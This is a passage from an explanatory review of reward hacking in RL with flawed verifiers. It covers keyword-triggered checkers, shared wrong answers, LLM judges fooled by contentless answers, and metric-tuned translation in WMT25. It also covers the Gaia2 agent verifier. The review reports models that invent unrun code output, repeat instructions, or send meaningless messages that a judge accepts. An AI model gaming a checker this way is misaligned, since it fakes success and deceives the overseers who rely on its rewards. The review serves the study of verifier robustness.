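| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
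| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. The checker's random errors and false rejections mostly slowed their learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its right answers.

False rejections are relatively safe because a model can avoid them only by finding another way to be right. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which was almost every answer at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then got better at arithmetic. Training wouldn't work if the checker rejected every right answer to some type of question, because the model would have nothing to learn from.

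Accepting near misses stalls training. Within about 50 steps, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers. Whole groups of answers then earned the same reward, so training no longer pushed the model to be more precise. Its accuracy didn't collapse, because getting close still required most of the arithmetic.

The two keywords had such different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened politely and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote code that was never run and made up its output.

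The pattern held across three random seeds and on a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. But these experiments cover only one task and only errors that the researchers designed, and real checkers can have several flaws at once.

### Why the initial error rate doesn't predict the result

Egashira and colleagues also tried two stricter versions of the near-miss checker, one that accepted near misses only above the right answer and one that accepted them only below it. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The model seems to learn to overestimate or underestimate when the checker's errors are all on one side.

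Two other quantities predicted the outcome better. One is how often the model already produces the pattern that triggers the error. The other is whether answers with that pattern tend to be right, which Egashira and colleagues measure with the *conditional advantage*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the pattern $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is how far answer $y$ would score above or below its group under a perfect checker. If $C(t)$ is positive, rewarding the pattern also rewards some good arithmetic.

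They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase that the checker always accepted. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original model's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. In that run, the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the original model's answers. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

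The same flaw can therefore ruin one model without affecting another. A different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this task, so the flaw had no effect on it. Consistency also matters, since the original models didn't learn to exploit the flaw when the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

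### Mistakes shared across questions

The 95% in the opening example assumed that training raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) note that this is the theoretical optimum when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and show how actual training departs from it. They used a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer to 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for each question, and in others it was the same for all 64. The checker's error rate was the same in both kinds of run.

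Before training, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong, averaged over questions. After training, this fell to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer, with accuracy reaching 97%. It rose to 16% when all the questions shared the same wrong answer, with accuracy reaching 84%. The difference disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every question a separate copy of the model.

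The reason is that one set of parameters produces the answers to all the questions. If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on a share $u$ of questions, and accepts a share $V$ of the model's answers overall, then the wrong answer scores $1-V$ above average where it passes and $V$ below average where it fails. The average push across questions is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A wrong answer that passes on 60% of questions gets a push of +0.2 while the model's acceptance rate is 40%, and −0.2 once that rate reaches 80%. This assumes that the model is equally likely to give the wrong answer to every question. In general, the push depends on how often the wrong answer passes when the model gives it.

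Whether wrongly accepted answers are shared or scattered affects which flaws to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. The model was 98.7% accurate after they removed the shared wrong answer, but 90.9% accurate after they removed the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. By the same logic, an overseer should worry more about a score that never penalises a missing "not" than about a few scattered mistakes in an answer key.

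The size of the effect is uncertain. In ten runs with the shared wrong answer, its final share of accepted answers ranged from 2% to 56%, and some learning rates reversed the direction of change. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training.

Two studies of larger models in Gupta and Joshi's survey also suggest that errors tied to particular questions do limited damage. In one, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on separate tests. In the other, Zhu and Kang put a model's own wrong answers in the answer key. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower when these answers made up 10% of the key, and 9.8 points lower when they made up all of it.

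### Rule-based and model-based checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether a more accurate checker also trains a better model. They first compared checkers on 8,000 answers to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but these checkers also rejected about 14% of correct answers, and a larger share when a stronger model had written them.

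Huang and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. In some runs, they had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. They tried this small model both without further training and after fine-tuning it to check answers.

| Second checker | Share of its acceptances that were right | Share of right answers it recovered | Trained model's best average on six benchmarks |
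|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Small language model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned checker was better on both static measures, but the model trained with it was worse. For about the first 450 steps, the checker's rewards agreed closely with GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of answers. Then the rewards jumped, while GPT-4o marked fewer and fewer answers correct. The model had learned to produce text with no mathematical content, which the checker accepted. The 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, so it doesn't reflect the collapse at the end.

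Huang and colleagues then tested a range of checkers with meaningless or manipulative answers. Checkers that write out their reasoning before the verdict were often easy to fool, and in the worst case one accepted 78% of one type of bad answer. Two checkers that give only a verdict accepted about 1% or less of the main types of bad answer. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with one of these two, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

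The small language model had also failed many of these tests before fine-tuning, although the training run that used it showed no sign of exploitation. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaws. If so, a stronger model might exploit a checker that a weaker one did not. Gupta and Joshi describe other runs in which models did find such flaws. In one, 94% of the outputs became a single stock phrase that the judge accepted.

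#### Why rewards alone can't reveal the problem

Huang and colleagues noticed the collapse because they had GPT-4o's verdicts to compare with the rewards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the rewards alone can't reveal such a problem. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. The model's accuracy is $p(1-q)$ if the checker never rejects a right answer. If $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%, accuracy falls from 45% to 40%. In general, it falls when

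$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The training record shows $p$ but not $q$. Two training runs can have the same questions, answers and verdicts even if every accepted answer is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. An alarm that uses only the record can't tell them apart, and collecting more verdicts from the same checker doesn't help.

A person reading the answers would notice them turning into nonsense, but only by using knowledge that the verdicts don't contain. Moya and colleagues propose checking some of the accepted answers directly and using the results to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the correction reversed the fall in accuracy.

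### Similarity scores as rewards

Researchers ran into this problem with similarity scores years before RLVR. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles. For each article, the model produced its usual summary and a randomly varied one. If the varied summary had a higher ROUGE score against the human summary, training made the model more likely to produce it.

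Paulus and colleagues trained a summarization model on ROUGE alone, which raised its score on one version of the metric from 38.3 to 41.2, the highest of any model they tested on that dataset. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) recounts that people rated this model's summaries poorly for readability and relevance. Paulus and colleagues got more readable summaries by also training the model to predict the next word of the human summary. That model scored only 39.9, so an overseer who chose between the two by ROUGE would have picked the less readable one.

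#### Choosing translations by their scores

A metric can distort results even when nobody trains on it. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a system generates many translations of a sentence, uses a metric to compare each with all the others, and picks the one with the highest average score. Because the system's own outputs serve as the references, a mistake that many of them share can raise a translation's score.

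Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 translations of each sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used different metrics to choose among them. Each reference-based metric gave its highest score to the translations selected with it, and related metrics also scored those translations highly. But human raters found that translations selected with a single metric were not generally better than the system's ordinary output. Some were significantly worse, even though other trained metrics had scored them as better.

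For most of the language pairs tested, selecting translations by a single metric made them less accurate. In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a fluent translation in which the seller says the item is out of stock. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gain used to come from better fluency, which newer models already have.

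Combining many metrics worked better, and people rated translations from the best combination significantly above the ordinary output. A bad translation is less likely to score well on several metrics with different weaknesses than on one. However, only one person rated each translation, and all the translations came from one model.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examines scores for individual translations from English to Chinese. Selecting translations with COMET raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. The fall in BLEU proves little by itself, since BLEU also penalises good paraphrases. But Pombal and colleagues also found that selection distorted the relationship between COMET and human ratings. Selecting with a related metric, BLEURT, inflated COMET scores too, so evaluating with a different metric isn't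 a reliable safeguard if the two have similar biases.

Judge models had the same problem. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with one called Prometheus raised the average Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score and a character-matching score. Using a metric to choose training data caused less distortion than using it to choose the final translations.

### When BLEU works as a reward

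Similarity scores did better in more recent experiments with chat models. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took about 900 pairs of chatbot responses for which users had stated a preference. They then had strong language models write reference answers. BLEU with five references picked the preferred response 74% of the time, compared with about 77% for two existing reward models trained on human preferences and 65% for always choosing the longer response. With a single reference from a very weak model, BLEU picked the preferred response only 61% of the time, which is worse than choosing by length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning questions.

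Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the same idea as a baseline for their own method. The table gives average scores on benchmarks of open-ended tasks. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study and model | Before training | Imitating the references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
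|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Chang, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Chang, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Jiang, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 |
| Jiang, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 28.8 |

BLEU improved every model. Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by only one point in both studies, so the gains weren't a side effect of training on any reward. Chang and colleagues found BLEU competitive with a reward model, and human raters judged the resulting answers about equally good, but Jiang and colleagues found it clearly worse than both alternatives. The two studies used different training questions and references, which may explain part of the difference.

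The paper's own method gives credit for keywords from the reference, which make up about 15% of the reference's text, and for matching properties such as length and format. It scored 39.8 with the larger Qwen model and 31.1 with the smaller one, beating the reward model both times. Rewarding the words that carry the content therefore seems to work better than rewarding every matching phrase.

BLEU may have done better here than ROUGE did in 2017 because the models already wrote fluently and the references were good. When most of a model's answers are sensible, those closest to a good reference are often the better ones. The short training run may be another reason. Chang and colleagues made only one pass through 5,000 instructions, which may end before a model learns to raise its BLEU score without improving its answers. Huang and colleagues' model took about 450 steps to find the flaw in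 its checker.

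## Real systems tuned to automatic scores

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and researchers had often introduced the checker's flaws themselves. The 2025 WMT translation contest provides an example with a competitive system. A Tencent team trained a translation model partly on automatic scores. The organisers used similar scores to rank it, and bilingual raters then judged its translations.

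### Shy-hunyuan-MT

The contest compared 60 systems, of which 36 teams had submitted one each and the organisers had added the rest. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain that this was too many for people to rate in full. The organisers therefore used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems for each language pair. For most pairs it combined five scores:

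- MetricX and XCOMET, two metrics trained to predict human ratings, which use a reference translation.
- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two language models prompted to act as judges, which don't use a reference.
- CometKiwi, another trained metric, which doesn't use a reference either.

For each metric $m$, the organisers averaged system $s$'s scores over all paragraphs to get $x_s^{(m)}$, and then calculated

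$$z_s^{(m)} = \frac{x_s^{(m)} - \text{median}}{\text{best} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

The organisers put the five scores on a common scale in a way that limits the influence of very bad systems. They then averaged the scores and rescaled the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. An AutoRank of 5.8 therefore measures how far a system was behind the best one, not whether it came fifth or sixth.

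Tencent's system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in every language pair but one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they built it. They started with a model of seven billion parameters and trained it on translated texts, including data from earlier WMT contests. They then used GRPO with the reward

$$r = 0.2 \cdot \text{BLEU} + 0.4 \cdot \text{XCOMET} + 0.4 \cdot \text{DeepSeek}$$

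where the last term is a rating by the language model DeepSeek-V3. To translate a text, the system generates five candidates, and a second model, trained with the same reward, selects one or combines them.

The reward overlapped with the ranking because both used XCOMET, though in different sizes. DeepSeek-V3 also rated translations with GEMBA, the method used by the two judges in AutoRank. Zheng and colleagues took the high judge scores as a sign that the translations "align well with human preferences".

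The human raters marked errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. For Korean, they only marked errors, which counted as deductions, so scores closer to zero are better. A range of ranks means the ratings didn't clearly separate the systems within it. The ranks include the human translation.

| English to | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
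| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 |

According to the official tables, Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the winning group for three of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led or shared the lead among the systems in 14. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still good for its size. In ten pairs, it won the category for openly released models with at most 20 billion parameters.

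Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the reward may explain the gap between the automatic and human rankings. The contest can't confirm this, because people didn't rate the model as it was before the reward training. The training may have improved the translations by less than it raised the scores, or it may have made some translations worse.

#### What the five scores missed

The separate scores for Egyptian Arabic come from Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Higher scores are better in every row.

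| Score | Uses a reference | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | Yes | −5.7 | −7.6 | −7.8 |
| XCOMET | Yes | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 75.0 | 84.5 | 84.1 |
| Command A as judge | No | 76.3 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| Human raters | – | 3.2 | 60.6 | 77.0 |

All three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, including the two that hadn't been part of its reward. Both judges preferred the other two systems, but they gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 points, while people gave it 3. A likely reason for the low human score is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. MetricX and XCOMET ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first even though they had a reference that people rated above every system.

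Training on scores didn't necessarily cause this error. Several general-purpose models that the organisers had added, such as Aya Expanse 8B, also got fewer than four points from the raters. But a reward that can't detect the wrong variety of Arabic doesn't penalise a model for using it.

Another entry comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. CommandA-WMT was Command A with extra preference training, and it used minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among its translations. People rated both versions in eight language pairs. CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank in all eight and the higher human score in six, so the tuning often seems to have helped. From Czech to German, its human score was about one point lower. In Egyptian Arabic, its AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1 while its human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6.

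These results show a bias in automatic scores generally, but they can't isolate the effect of references. Three of the five scores in AutoRank don't use a reference, and Shy-hunyuan-MT led on trained metrics both with and without references. When Kocmi and colleagues published the preliminary ranking, they warned that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics in it. Averaging several metrics helps only partly, because trained metrics' scores are highly correlated and teams can also train on the judges.

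For Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages with little training data, the organisers didn't trust the other metrics, so they ranked systems only by comparing their output with reference translations. They used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. Bhojpuri was the pair that Shy-hunyuan-MT didn't win. It scored 28.8 on chrF++ and IRB-MT scored 28.9, but people gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 1.7 points out of 100 and IRB-MT 59.6. Zheng and colleagues hadn't trained Shy-hunyuan-MT on chrF++, yet the metric gave useless translations nearly the same score as mediocre ones.

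### When the reference is the worse translation

Professional agencies wrote the WMT25 references, and people rated these alongside the systems' translations rather than assuming they were correct. The human translation was in the winning group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. The table gives five examples. Its last column shows the average score from GPT-4.1 and Command A, which also judged the references.

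| English to | Reference's human rank | Reference's human score | Best system's human score | Reference's score from the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 | 72.9 |
| Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 69.7 |
| Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 74.6 |

The Icelandic reference beat the best system by about ten points. Kocmi and colleagues give the margin as 20 points in their text, but their tables show a gap that large only for news articles.

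An overseer who writes the reference is in the same position as these translators. A system that reproduced the Russian reference word for word would get a perfect comparison score, even though people gave nine systems a higher average rating than that reference. For Icelandic, however, moving closer to the reference would usually have improved a translation. The overseer can't tell from the comparison score which case they are in.

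Asking a model to grade the reference first wouldn't have solved the problem, because the judges gave their two lowest average scores to the Russian and Icelandic references, though one was mediocre and the other was the best translation available. Command A rated the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, perhaps because its developers hadn't optimised it for Icelandic.

The quality of a reference can also vary with the kind of text. The Russian translators scored 91.5 on fiction, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 49.5 on speech, where Gemini scored 74.8. An overseer's average accuracy may therefore poorly predict whether their answer to a particular question is better than the model's.

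The human ratings also contain errors. A translation researcher re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents and found that the original raters had missed some words that don't exist and marked some correct passages as wrong. The researcher thought the raters might have underestimated the human translation, but still found it clearly worse than Gemini's. About 4% of the human translation's words were in exceptionally natural passages that departed from the source's phrasing, compared with 1% or less for most of the systems. A freer reference translation may be excellent and still share few words with a correct but more literal one.

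#### References made by machines

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the automatic references for the 2026 contest were made. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, three metrics that don't need a reference scored the translations, and a program selected one translation of each document.

The first version of this program selected about 145 translations in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, it chose Russian for 51, because the metrics scored fluent Russian above the correct but less polished Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues also tried minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among the three best candidates. This removed only some of the errors, because candidates in the same wrong language raised each other's scores. A penalty based on a separate language detector removed all of them.

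People later rated the selected translations as a contest entry. The translations scored as well as those from the strongest systems when the program had kept a leading model's translation, but up to 17 points lower when it hadn't. The metrics were least useful for choosing between good candidates. Among the 2025 translations that people rated highest, CometKiwi's scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings.

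WMT also planned to have people rate every system that wasn't obviously broken, without publishing a preliminary automatic ranking. It encouraged translators to make the 2026 references by correcting machine translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for human translations written from scratch. The corrected translations may be better, or the judge may rank text higher when it stays close to the structure of the source. Either way, an overseer who corrected the model's answer would no longer have an independent reference.

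### Comparing an agent's actions with reference actions

Comparison can be more precise when the answer is a set of actions. *Gaia2* (2026), by Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, presents a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email, calendars and contacts. One task is to find every contact aged 24 or younger and add a year to their listed age. For each task, a person writes down the smallest set of actions that completes it, and a program called the ARE Verifier compares the agent's actions with this reference.

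A strict comparison would reject many successful runs, so the verifier allows for several kinds of variation:

- It ignores actions that only read information. An agent can search the contacts in any way it likes, and only actions that change something or send a message count.
- It enforces an order only where one action depends on another. The agent can update the contacts in any sequence.
- It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, but a language model decides whether the wording of a message is equivalent to the reference.
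- If an action has to happen at a certain time, it can be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The verifier requires the agent to use each action-taking tool exactly as many times as the reference does, and to match every reference action. An agent that puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects it therefore fails, even though the calendar ends up right. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it separates agents that get things right the first time from those that repair their mistakes.

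The verifier also assumes that there is only one correct way to do the task. If the reference solution sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the agent fails. Task writers try to prevent this by stating the user's wishes clearly, much as Chandak and colleagues removed questions with several correct answers.

#### Agreement with human labels

Froger and colleagues labelled 450 runs by hand and compared the verifier with a language model that received all the agent's actions and the criteria in a single prompt.

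| Method | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that were successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that the method accepted. Together, the figures imply that about a third of the runs were successful. The language model alone therefore accepted roughly a third of the failed runs, while the verifier accepted less than 1% of them and rejected 5% of the successful ones.

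Both methods used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from dividing the comparison into small, mostly exact checks. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept precision at 0.98 but lowered recall to 0.89. Froger and colleagues had written the verifier's prompts with Llama.

The labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give. If a labeller followed the rule about equivalent actions, rejecting a run that sensibly used the other messaging app would count as correct. The 5% may therefore leave out some runs that a user would have been happy with.

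#### Training against the verifier

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, an agent in training learned to exploit it in search tasks. In these tasks, the agent only has to find information and report it to the user, so the verifier can compare only the final message. The verdict then depends almost entirely on a language model's judgement of the wording, a flexible check that lets the verifier recognise a correct answer in different words. The agent exploited this check by sending messages that the language model accepted even though they contained no meaningful answer.

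Froger and colleagues then added a check on message style that works the same way for every task, and it prevented the problem in later experiments. They don't report how common the false acceptances had become, or how precise the corrected verifier is for an agent trained against it.
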